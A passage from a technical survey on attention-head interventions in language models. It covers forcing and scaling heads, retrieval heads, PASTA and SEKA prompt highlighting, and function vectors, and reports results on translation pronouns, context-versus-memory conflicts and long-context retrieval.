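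In this test, the model scores translations instead of writing its own. It receives the English text, the correct German translation of the earlier sentences, and three versions of the current German sentence that differ in the pronoun. An item counts as right if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct version. Müller and colleagues stress that this shows only that the correct version is more probable than the wrong ones. The model might produce a different sentence if it translated freely.

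Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2020), in *Document-level Neural MT*, built a similar set of 14,000 items for French. "They" becomes *elles* if it refers to a feminine noun, such as *tartes* (pies), and *ils* if it refers to a masculine one. Each French item has only two versions, so guessing would score 50%.

### Forcing a head to attend to a word

Mąka and colleagues studied OPUS-MT, a small English-to-German translation model, and NLLB-200, a multilingual one with about 600 million parameters. In both, an encoder processes the English text and a decoder writes the translation. Encoder heads attend to the English, decoder heads attend to the German written so far, and cross-attention heads let the decoder attend to the English. The researchers used each model in its original single-sentence form and also trained versions that receive one or three earlier sentences.

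Their method, Modifying Heads, works on the raw scores that a head computes before they become attention weights. At position i, the head gives every word j a score H_ij, and its attention weight is exp(H_ij) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all words. To give n chosen words a combined weight of C, the method replaces the score of each with

H̃_ij = log [ C / (n(1 − C)) × Σ_k exp(H_ik) ]

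where the sum covers only the words that were not chosen.

Suppose there is one chosen word, the exponentials of the other words' scores sum to 10, and C is 0.99. The chosen word's new score is log(0.99 / 0.01 × 10) = log 990, or about 6.9, which gives it a weight of 990 / (990 + 10) = 0.99, equal to C. The other words keep their scores, so they share the remaining 1% in their original proportions. The head's result a_h becomes almost exactly v_j, the vector it computes from the chosen word.

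Mąka and colleagues changed the heads' attention only at the pronoun. They made heads attend from the pronoun to its antecedent, in English or in German, and also from the German pronoun to the English one. The German antecedent has two possible positions, because a decoder predicts each word at the position of the word before it. It outputs *Fledermaus* at the position of *eine* ("a") and takes *Fledermaus* as input only at the next position. Either position might carry the noun's gender, so the researchers tested them separately.

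The intervention gives the model a hint, because the experimenter identifies the antecedent from the test set's annotations, and finding it is part of the model's task. A gain therefore does not show that the head could find the antecedent unaided.

Setting C to 0.01 instead makes the head ignore the word. This is a narrower test than ablation because the head still attends to everything else. If accuracy falls, the model depends on that head attending to that word. Mąka and colleagues also tried spreading a head's attention at the pronoun evenly over all words, which is closer to removing the head. The results matched those at C = 0.01.

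### Six kinds of head

Mąka and colleagues classify heads by how much each one attends to the word and how accuracy changes at the two extremes. The same head can fall into different classes for different words.

| Class | Attends to the word | Accuracy falls at C = 0.01 | Accuracy rises at C = 0.99 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no | no | no | The head has no role in the choice. |
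| Attending and fully responsive | yes | yes | yes | The model uses the head and could use it more. |
| Attending and negatively responsive | yes | yes | no | The head already helps as much as it can. |
| Attending and positively responsive | yes | no | yes | It attends too weakly on some items, and other heads support the items the model gets right. |
| Attending and non-responsive | yes | no | no | It serves some other purpose. |
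| Non-attending and positively responsive | no | no | yes | The head could help, but the model does not use it this way. |

The last class consists of latent heads, which Mąka and colleagues call underutilized. One is the eighth head in OPUS-MT's second encoder layer, which pays little attention to the English antecedent. Forcing it to do so raised accuracy by up to 2 points. In NLLB-200, forcing the attention of the sixth head in decoder layer 10 raised accuracy by 2 points in the single-sentence version and 3 in the version with context. Another head, in layer 9, added about 2 points in both. These gains are small, though the 99% margin of error for one accuracy score is only about one point on all 12,000 items. The margin is about two points for the single-sentence models, which can answer only the 2,400 items with the antecedent in the same sentence.

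The largest effect came from a head that the model already uses, the fourth in OPUS-MT's last decoder layer. Making it ignore the German antecedent lowered the score by more than 10 points, and making it attend fully to the antecedent raised the score by more than 5. A loss from ablation together with a gain from boosting is the strongest of the four combinations of results.

Decoder heads mattered most in both models. One plausible reason is that the German *eine Fledermaus* shows its gender, while the English "a bat" does not. The test gives the model a correct German translation of the earlier sentences. In real use, the model would rely on its own translation, which may contain a different noun or the wrong one.

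Whether a head counts as latent can depend on the language. The third head in NLLB-200's decoder layer 10 attends moderately to German antecedents, and forcing it to attend to them improves accuracy by almost 3 points. The same head attends little to French antecedents, but forcing it to attend to them still helps.

Boosting two heads at once usually kept most of the gains from boosting each one alone. Mąka and colleagues measured the overlap as the share of the summed gains that disappears when both heads are forced together. It was mostly below 20% for German and between 15% and 26% for French. At 20%, two heads that each add 3 points alone would add 4.8 points together. So these heads are far from fully redundant, unlike the pair in the second toy model.

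### Why a loss at C = 0.99 is ambiguous

Mąka and colleagues disregard any fall in accuracy at C = 0.99. Suppose that in the worked case the chosen word's exponential was originally 2, and that another word accounted for 5 of the remaining 10. Forcing raises the chosen word's weight from 17% to 99% and cuts the other word's from 42% to 0.5%. If accuracy then falls, the model may have needed the other word, so the fall isn't evidence that attending to the antecedent is harmful. They disregard gains at C = 0.01 for a similar reason, so none of the six classes would identify a head that lowers accuracy by attending to the antecedent.

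They treat gains at C = 0.99 as easier to interpret, but the same problem applies in principle. If the head had been attending to a noun of the wrong gender, accuracy might rise simply because it stopped reading that noun. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the latent heads. Spreading attention evenly would also take most of the weight off a misleading noun, so it should have raised accuracy too. Instead, it generally had the same effect as C = 0.01, which changes almost nothing for a head that already ignores the antecedent.

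### Searching larger models

Testing every head this way takes a lot of GPU time in larger models. EuroLLM 9B, a language model built for European languages, has 1,344 heads. With ten pairs of positions to test per head, testing them all on ContraPro takes 13,440 evaluations and 5,824 hours of GPU time. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found a faster method that reduced the GPU time to 175 hours.

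They first define a loss for each item:

L = max(0, P(wrong) − P(right))

P(right) is the probability of the correct pronoun and P(wrong) that of the most probable wrong one, so the loss is zero whenever the model is right. They then compute how L would change if a head attended slightly more to a given word. Since a_h is the sum of A_j v_j over all words, this is

∂L/∂A_j = (∂L/∂a_h) · v_j

The dot product is negative when v_j, the vector the head reads from word j, points in a direction that would reduce the error. One backward pass gives this number for every head and word. Mąka and colleagues average it over the test set, rank the combinations of head and word, and run the real intervention on the top 3%.

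A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but forcing a head to C = 0.99 is a very large one. For individual items, the gradient sometimes changed sign as C increased. Averaged gradients were more reliable. In EuroLLM 1.7B, the smaller version of the model, their correlation with the actual change in accuracy was 0.28 across all combinations and 0.70 among those that raised accuracy. The head's ordinary attention to the word had a correlation of only 0.05 with the change, so it is almost no help in predicting whether increasing that attention would improve accuracy.

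Helpful heads are also rare. In three of the settings where the researchers checked the ranking against a full sweep, every combination that improved accuracy by more than the margin of error was in the top 1%, so at most one combination in a hundred helped that much. By contrast, when Wang and Veitch trained an edit at each of 24 random heads, 5 matched the best result. A head's location matters much more when the head keeps its own matrices than when an edit is trained there.

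The follow-up tests four language models (the two EuroLLMs, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B) on translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Besides pronouns, it covers three other choices that depend on context: the formal or informal "you", the case endings of nouns, and what the researchers call "auxiliary", where English omits a verb ("I did") that the other language has to state.

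Mąka and colleagues distinguish three things that people may mean by a head's function. The head may attend to a word, which its average attention weight measures. Its attention to that word may be necessary, meaning that performance drops at C = 0.01, or beneficial, meaning that performance rises at C = 0.99. The last two correspond to a head being necessary and being sufficient to improve performance, but they apply to one link between two words instead of the head's whole output.

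### Attending without being needed

Some heads attend strongly to a relevant word, yet accuracy hardly responds to either change. In EuroLLM 1.7B, head 14-9 (the ninth head in layer 14) attends from the place where the model chooses the German pronoun to the English one, and head 24-9 attends to the earlier verb in the auxiliary task. The model doesn't need these heads to attend to those words. If raising C above a head's normal attention failed to improve accuracy only because the head already did its job perfectly, accuracy should still fall when C drops below that level. Mąka and colleagues tried eleven values of C from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no statistically significant fall at the low end.

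Their explanation is redundancy, since other heads such as 15-9 attend to similar positions. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the information the head takes from those positions didn't affect the choice. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to lower the attention of all the similar heads together and see whether accuracy drops.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found much the same with grammar. Four heads in GPT-2 small consistently attend from a verb to its subject, such as from "is" to "flower" in "The flower by the bed is". Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend only to the other noun, "bed", and compared the probabilities of continuations such as "blooming" and "made". On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The average fell from 0.94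 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

They also tried the intervention on random sets of four other heads. On the measure based on pairs of continuations, random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too often to conclude that the four syntax heads are special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just under the usual 5% threshold. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information about the subject is also available elsewhere, or that the heads mattered only earlier in training. The intervention may also leak information. "Bed" comes after "flower", so the vector at "bed" can contain information about the flower, and a head that reads only "bed" may still pick some of it up.

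### Heads that help with more than one word

A few heads improved accuracy when forced to attend to different words, in different languages and for different choices. Mąka and colleagues call these general-purpose heads and suggest that they add a common component to the residual stream that is useful for several tasks. Examples are 18-6 and 18-14 in EuroLLM 1.7B, 25-4 in EuroLLM 9B and 18-3 in Gemma 3.

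General-purpose heads complicate the idea that a latent head has a dormant skill for one job, such as looking up antecedents. Head 18-6 may just pass on whatever it reads in a form that later layers use well, so that any informative word helps. The gain would still be real, but it would be evidence about the head's output more than about a function it performs.

These shared heads may help explain how training on one problem affects another. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Train*, gave translation models extra training examples of one kind and tested them on all the others. In a seven-billion-parameter model, examples of omitted verbs in German raised accuracy on that task by 12.5 points, and on the same task in Spanish, French and Russian by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Examples of Spanish pronouns raised the Spanish pronoun score by 21.5 points and no other score by more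 than 0.9.

The 2026 results for EuroLLM 1.7B show a similar pattern. The heads that help with omitted verbs are largely the same across languages, while the heads that help with pronouns overlap much less. Heads that *attend* to the relevant words overlap heavily in both cases, so someone judging by attention alone would wrongly predict strong transfer for pronouns. This suggests that training takes effect in the beneficial heads. But the evidence covers only a few tasks, in different models, and nobody has yet shown that training makes these heads attend more.

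### Making the boost permanent

Forcing a head requires someone to mark the antecedent in every text, so Mąka and colleagues trained single heads to attend to it without this help. They trained only the matrices that determine one head's attention weights, so that these reproduced the head's attention at C = 0.99. They froze the rest of the model, including the matrices that determine what the head reads and writes.

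This is better evidence about the head than Wang and Veitch's trained edits, which the optimiser fitted directly to the desired answers. Here the training target is only an attention pattern, and the loss doesn't depend on which pronoun is correct, so any gain in accuracy is a by-product of attending to the right word.

The table gives gains in percentage points on ContraPro. OPUS-MT started at 81.5% with no context, 78.4% with one earlier sentence and 79.1% with three. EuroLLM 1.7B started at 83.1% with one earlier sentence.

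| Model | Head | Attends to | Forced | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, no context | decoder 6-4 | German antecedent | +5.71 | +4.96 |
| OPUS-MT, one earlier sentence | decoder 6-4 | German antecedent | +5.18 | +3.73 |
| OPUS-MT, three earlier sentences | decoder 6-4 | German antecedent | +7.20 | +2.96 |
| OPUS-MT, three earlier sentences | cross-attention 5-1 | English pronoun | +2.56 | +2.15 |
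| EuroLLM 1.7B | 19-4 | German antecedent | +2.84 | +2.72 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 18-6 | German antecedent | +3.00 | +2.25 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 21-15 | English pronoun | +3.58 | +1.00 |

Training one head therefore gained up to 5 points and did little harm to translation in general. BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, changed by about 0.1 in OPUS-MT and by at most about 0.2 for the EuroLLM heads in the table. Training head 18-6 on the other possible location of the antecedent lowered BLEU by 0.5.

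The gap between the two columns measures how much of the forced gain came from the hint. In OPUS-MT, training recovered 87% of the forced gain without context but only 41% with three earlier sentences as context. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the head may have had too little training on distant antecedents, because the antecedent was two or more sentences back in only about a fifth of the 8,347 training examples. Alternatively, the vectors that reach the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent, in which case more examples would not help.

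Distance can't explain every gap between forced and trained gains. Head 21-15 had the largest forced gain in EuroLLM, but training recovered only 28% of it, even though the English pronoun is in the sentence being translated. Training recovered 84% of the forced gain for head 5-1 in OPUS-MT, which attends to the same kind of word. The most useful EuroLLM head to train was 19-4, so ranking the heads by forced gain would have put the wrong one first. The EuroLLM figures also need some caution because the training examples and the test items both come from film subtitles, whereas the OPUS-MT heads were trained on transcripts of talks, which are unrelated to the test.

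### When there is no room to improve

Accuracy near 100% can hide the effects of both boosting and ablation. On French pronouns, NLLB-200 already scored 95% without context and 92% with it, and Mąka and colleagues think this may be why its heads responded less than in German. In the follow-up, EuroLLM 1.7B scored 96% on Russian case endings, leaving at most 4 percentage points to gain.

None of the gains for formality or case endings was statistically significant. High starting scores explain only part of this, since Gemma 3 had plenty of room to improve on its 45% for formality in Polish. The researchers note that the data for these two tasks did not mark which earlier word determines the right form. They could therefore only make heads attend to the corresponding English word, which may not indicate that form.

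In a standard name-choice task, a model completes a text such as "Then Tom and Anna went to the house. Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time, which left almost no room for accuracy to improve, so Mąka and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 5.26 without intervention, and forcing head 20-14 raised it by more than 57%, to about 8.3. If these were the only two names the model could choose, the odds in favour of the right one would rise from roughly 190 to 1 to about 3,900 to 1.

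Head 20-14 did this by attending to the first mention of the *wrong* name. Presumably, its output lowers the score of the name it attends to or directs later heads away from that name. Another head, 20-12, increased the logit difference when forced to attend to either name. As in translation, heads that already attended strongly to a name generally did not increase the logit difference when forced to attend to it more.

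## Reading facts from the prompt: scaling heads up and down

A scaling factor, unlike a steering vector, can't contain information about the answer, so any gain must come from something the model already computes. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) reports that multiplying a single head's output by a negative factor raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2%. This reversed the head's output instead of boosting it. Boosting heads had much smaller effects.

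### Memory heads and in-context heads

Each prompt Yu and colleagues used makes a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can give the memorised answer (Warsaw) or the in-context answer (London). They paired every country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, and ran them through Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads.

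To find heads that favour one answer, they computed for each head

(u_London − u_Warsaw) · W_O a_h

where u_London and u_Warsaw are the vectors that the model's last step uses to turn the residual stream into a score for each word. The result is positive if the head's output directly favours London and negative if it favours Warsaw. It leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

They did this on 200 examples, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. They then tried a range of factors on the most promising heads and chose one "memory head", 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15), and one "in-context head", 19.14. The best factor for the memory head was −0.7, which reverses the direction of its output.

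On all 62,992 prompts, this raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Boosting the in-context head added only about 12 percentage points to in-context answers. Boosting the memory head raised memorised answers from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this last increase was small because MLP blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge, so changing attention heads may not be enough.

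Part of the large effect is a change in how the model phrases its answers. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began by repeating the opening of the prompt ("The capital of Poland is"). Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the in-context city, which accounts for nearly all of the in-context answers. Many of the original answers named neither city, usually because the model just repeated the country's name. The intervention may therefore have made the model copy the prompt's sentence more often, which would produce "London" without the model weighing one fact against the other.

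It is also unclear what the memory head contributes. The words its output matrices promote most strongly are largely geographical, which fits a role in recalling capitals. But another head, 11.11, had a similar effect when Yu and colleagues reversed it, and its output showed no geographical pattern. They also tested the same heads and factors on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, such as which company developed a product. In-context and memorised answers both became less common there, and more answers were invalid.

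### A shift in balance

Suppose the in-context head adds 1.5 to London's score and the memory head adds 2 to Warsaw's. London's lead is

1.5 − 2 = −0.5

so the model answers Warsaw. Halving the memory head's output changes the lead to +0.5, and doubling the in-context head's output changes it to +1. Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 changes it to 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9. All three make the model answer London, but none of them makes it any better at finding London in the prompt or at recalling Warsaw. They only change which of two available answers wins.

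This helps when the prompt corrects an outdated fact, but does harm when the prompt contains a falsehood that the model should ignore. A fair test would mix the two cases. If the model only relied more on the prompt, its accuracy would rise in the first case and fall in the second, whereas a model that had become better at choosing the correct source would gain overall. Yu and colleagues used only one kind of prompt, so their results can't distinguish these two possibilities.

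If two groups of heads compete, removing either group should favour the other. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) uses this to make a model rely more on its memory or more on the prompt. It ranks heads with a form of activation patching, then removes those that work against the desired source.

Changing the prompt can also shift the balance between memory and context. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models without scaling any heads. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, more than Yu and colleagues achieved by reversing a head. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite a finding from the work that introduced ParaConflict, a 2025 benchmark for such conflicts, that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's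 label may therefore hold only for the prompts used to assign it.

### Finding one line in a long text

A task with only one correct answer avoids part of this problem. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) gave models a long list of lines, each with a random name and a number of up to five digits, and asked for the number on one line. The model can't have memorised the answer. LongChat-7B, a model built for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, was right 98% of the time at 9,000 tokens but only 32% at 31,000.

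Lee and colleagues removed each head in turn and measured accuracy on medium and long inputs. Removing a single head could raise or lower accuracy by about 20 points, and the direction was usually the same at both lengths. They classed heads as harmful if removing them raised accuracy at both lengths, and as helpful if removing them lowered it at both.

They then scaled whole groups of heads by small amounts. Multiplying the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%. Multiplying the helpful heads by 0.9 lowered accuracy sharply. Multiplying the harmful heads by 0.9 and the helpful heads by 1.1 worked better than weakening the harmful heads alone.

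Ablation therefore correctly predicted which heads to boost, although a necessary head need not help when boosted. However, the 24-point gain came from weakening heads, and the boost was applied on top of that, in an already altered model. There was also no comparison group of randomly chosen heads, although weakening the helpful heads lowered accuracy, so not just any small change improves it.

A head may also be too large a unit to adjust. Removing head 18 in layer 1 raised accuracy more than removing any other head, but most of this gain came from the 94th of the 128 numbers (channels) in its output. When Lee and colleagues removed only that channel, accuracy rose by 12 points. Removing some of the other channels lowered accuracy.

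Testing every head for every task would take too long, so Lee and colleagues learned the factors by gradient descent. One version of their method has a factor for each head, 1,024 in all for LongChat-7B, and the other has one for each channel, about 131,000 in all. For each task, they trained the factors on only 50 made-up examples with the right format but random contents. The table includes a second task, in which the model lists the most common words in a long text.

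| Model and task | Length in tokens | Unmodified | Factor per head | Factor per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, finding a line | 31,000 | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B, finding a line | 16,000 | 42% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, finding a line | 31,000 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, common words | 32,000 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, common words | 64,000 | 0.1% | 21.8% | 95.7% |

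LongChat-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a point. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, also reached 80% on LongChat-7B's longest inputs, but it trained about 4.2 million weights.

These results are better evidence of an existing ability than the trained edits for truthfulness were. The numbers in the training examples were random, so the factors can't contain any of the answers. The model has to get each digit from the prompt, using its own attention and matrices. But because training adjusted every head at once, the results don't show that any particular head was responsible.

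Competition still plays a part. In one example the right number was 24819 and the unmodified model answered 24856. Lee and colleagues looked at the scores for the fourth digit, where the two answers diverge. The wrong digit, 5, was ahead, but the right digit, 1, also stood out clearly. Rescaling the heads lowered the score for 5 and raised the score for 1. The model had already partly found the right line, but other information outweighed it. Since only one of these digits is correct, the shift also improves accuracy.

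Scaling factors learned for finding common words also helped on a similar word-counting task, but did not transfer well to one that requires following a chain of variable assignments. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the format. Showing LongChat-7B one worked example in the prompt, without changing any head, raised its accuracy on the longest inputs from 32% to 50%.

### Retrieval heads

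Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that retrieve information from long texts in general. They inserted a short sentence (the "needle") into a long unrelated text and asked the model about that sentence. They counted a head as copying a word if the word it attended to most was in the needle and was also the word the model was producing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold they set for a retrieval head.

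Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while ablating random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were ablated, models typically recovered part of the needle, because weaker heads still copied fragments of it. When more heads were ablated, the models made up an answer. The same ablation did little harm when a model answered from memory, but hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step and had to refer back to the question.

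This method finds only heads that copy words literally. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, wanted heads that also work when the answer depends on the meaning of a passage. Their method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes towards the answer because of each word it reads:

φ_j = A_j (u · W_O v_j)

Here u is the vector that scores the correct answer. Summing these values over all positions j gives the same kind of total that Yu and colleagues computed for London and Warsaw. LOCOS instead sums them over the needle and subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, adjusted for length, so a head scores highly only if its support for the answer comes from the needle.

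Suppose the answer is "Yuki" and the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head might give those words 30% of its attention but write nothing that favours "Yuki". Another might give them only 8% and still add 1.3 to the score of "Yuki". An attention-based method would choose the first head, while LOCOS would choose the second.

Gema and colleagues tested the heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the relevant passage. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely answers match the reference answers. Ablating 50 heads chosen by LOCOS reduced the score to 0.000. Ablating 50 chosen by Wu and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.292, and ablating 50 random heads left it nearly unchanged. The ablations did not affect recall of memorised facts or simple arithmetic.

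They call this mean ablation, but they replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where the head attends, with an average. The head still produces an output, but its attention no longer depends on the question.

This result could be circular, since removing heads that directly raise the answer's score is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated heads that contribute strongly to the answer's score, but mostly from outside the needle. This did no more damage than ablating random heads, so the damage depends on whether the contribution comes from the needle. They treat the whole set of heads as one circuit and don't claim that each head matters individually. Only two or three of their ten top-ranked heads were also in the top ten from activation patching.

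This evidence shows that retrieval heads are necessary, but it doesn't show that boosting them would help. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used these heads less directly. They zeroed a model's retrieval heads, collected the worse answers it then gave, and trained the intact model to prefer its own normal answers to those. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens.

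The same training with random heads zeroed raised it to 47.04, so more than a quarter of the gain did not depend on the choice of heads. For Qwen3-8B at that length, zeroing random heads worked slightly better (45.86 against 45.62). The training can also change any part of the model, so an improvement doesn't show that the retrieval heads became stronger.

### Choosing heads by boosting them

Researchers can also choose heads without ablation, by testing whether boosting them helps. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with PASTA, a method that lets a user emphasize part of a prompt. In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of words outside that part by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

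If a head normally gives the highlighted words 10% of its attention, the new share is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92

and if it gives them 0.1%, the new share is only about 9%. Mąka and colleagues' method for pronouns forces every head to the same share. PASTA has much less effect on heads that almost ignore the highlighted words, so it is less suited to finding latent heads.

Zhang and colleagues chose heads by reweighting each one alone on about 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranking the heads by the resulting performance, and keeping those near the top for every task. In LLaMA-7B, the best sets had 50 to 100 heads. The average score over the four tasks rose from 67.3 to 95.5. When they chose the heads for each task using only the other three, the average was still 85.9, which is good evidence that some heads are useful for highlighting in general. On the task they examined most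 closely, reweighting every head made the model perform worse than reweighting none.

The largest gain was on CounterFact, where each prompt gives an old fact and a new one, for example that someone was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player. LLaMA-7B ranked the new fact above the old one in 58.5% of cases without PASTA and 99.6% with it. Both answers are in the prompt, and the highlighted words contain the right one. The intervention therefore steers the model towards one of the two answers, as in the toy model of London and Warsaw.

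Highlighting an instruction can make a model follow it more often but use the rest of the prompt less accurately. In another task, GPT-J had to extract a person's occupation from a biography and return it in JSON, a structured data format. Highlighting the instruction raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share of outputs with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in LLaMA-7B as they reweighted more heads.

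PASTA is slow because it needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient implementations never store. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change an earlier step. A head's raw score for a word is the dot product of a query vector q and the word's key vector k, divided by a constant. For highlighted words their method, SEKA, replaces the key with

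k → k + g P k

where g sets the strength and P is a matrix that keeps only certain directions of k. (The full version averages two such terms.) This adds g (q · Pk) to the dot product. In a speed test SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt, and PASTA added 1.03.

Li and colleagues found P by comparing the keys of the same passage when the question was about it and when it was not. They applied SEKA only to heads whose keys differed enough between the two cases, so they chose heads by their response to relevance, without ablating or boosting them first. As controls, they replaced P with a random projection, first in the selected heads and then in all heads. The pronoun task in the table asks the model to rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" or "she".

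| Model and task | Unmodified | PASTA | SEKA | Random P, selected heads | Random P, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, CounterFact | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 42.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 | 55.6 |

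On CounterFact, the two Qwen models improve greatly even with random directions, and Qwen3-14B does better when the random version changes every head than when it changes only the selected ones. A likely reason is that a random projection preserves, on average, a fixed fraction of every dot product, so it raises a head's score for a highlighted word whenever that score is already positive. When the task is only to choose between two stated facts, a crude increase in attention may be enough, and success is weak evidence about the heads.

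The pronoun task is more demanding because the model has to follow the instruction while preserving the biography. The crude version did serious damage on this task, and restricting it to the selected heads prevented most of that damage on Qwen3-4B. This suggests that the choice of heads matters, but the restricted version also affects fewer heads. Testing a random set of the same size would show whether the choice itself makes a difference.

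Li and colleagues also tested questions whose answer lay in one of 30 passages. Models usually find such answers more easily near the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. Highlighting roughly the 5th to the 25th passage reversed this pattern, and the models did best in the middle. Highlighting all 30 passages didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy in the middle, so the gain depended on highlighting roughly the right part of the text. With a suitable number of heads, though, Li and colleagues could improve accuracy in the middle with little loss at either end, so the gain was not simply a trade of accuracy between positions.

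## Learning from examples in the prompt: head outputs that set the task

A user can teach a language model a simple task by putting worked examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a good model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry much of the information about which task to perform. When they added the average output of ten such heads as GPT-J processed prompts without examples, its accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

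### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues begin with about 100 prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and average what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "small", and run the model on these corrupted prompts. For one head at a time, they replace the head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is

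P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

This is activation patching in the denoising direction, so a high score means that the head's usual output is sufficient to restore some of the lost probability. Todd and colleagues average the scores over many tasks and keep the heads at the top of the list, which in GPT-J means 10 of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

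v = Σ_h W_O ā_h

where ā_h is the average of a_h over the intact prompts. To test it, they add v to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals of countries and English-to-French translation.

| Model | Heads in the sum | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
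|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. In GPT-J, the vector could replace the examples for a little over half of those questions. Including the other questions made little difference. Results varied between tasks, with 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for the past tense of verbs.

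The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym of x appeared in 0.3% of continuations without the vector and 67.7% with it. Sometimes the effect was broader than the task. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours", French for "every day".

Later layers must work out the antonym after a function vector sets the task, because adding the same vector to every word cannot turn each one into its opposite. If adding v to "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Consistent with this, the vector has almost no effect when Todd and colleagues add it near the end of the network. The vector also does more than make typical answers more likely. A substitute vector that promoted the same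 100 words as the antonym vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, although one that matched the scores of the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%.

### What the vector establishes about the heads

Adding the function vector is enough to improve performance, but the experiment doesn't show that boosting the heads would be. Todd and colleagues add the vector directly to the residual stream at a single layer, although the heads are in several layers. The heads still produce the outputs they normally would on a prompt without examples. Multiplying those outputs might not help, because the prompt contains no task for the heads to pass on.

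Even so, this is better evidence about the heads than most steering provides. The truthfulness vectors pushed heads far outside their normal range, and trained edits contained information from thousands of labelled answers. A function vector consists of outputs that the heads produce on ten-example prompts, at their normal strength. It also can't contain the answer to a particular question, because the same vector is used for every word.

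The heads in the sum may do different jobs. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates two parts of learning from examples. In a prompt that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the model has to recognise that the answer must be one of those two labels and work out which one fits the new review. Yang, Cho and Inoue look for "task-recognition" heads, whose outputs lie mostly along the directions that score the possible labels, and "task-learning" heads, whose outputs favour the right label over the others.

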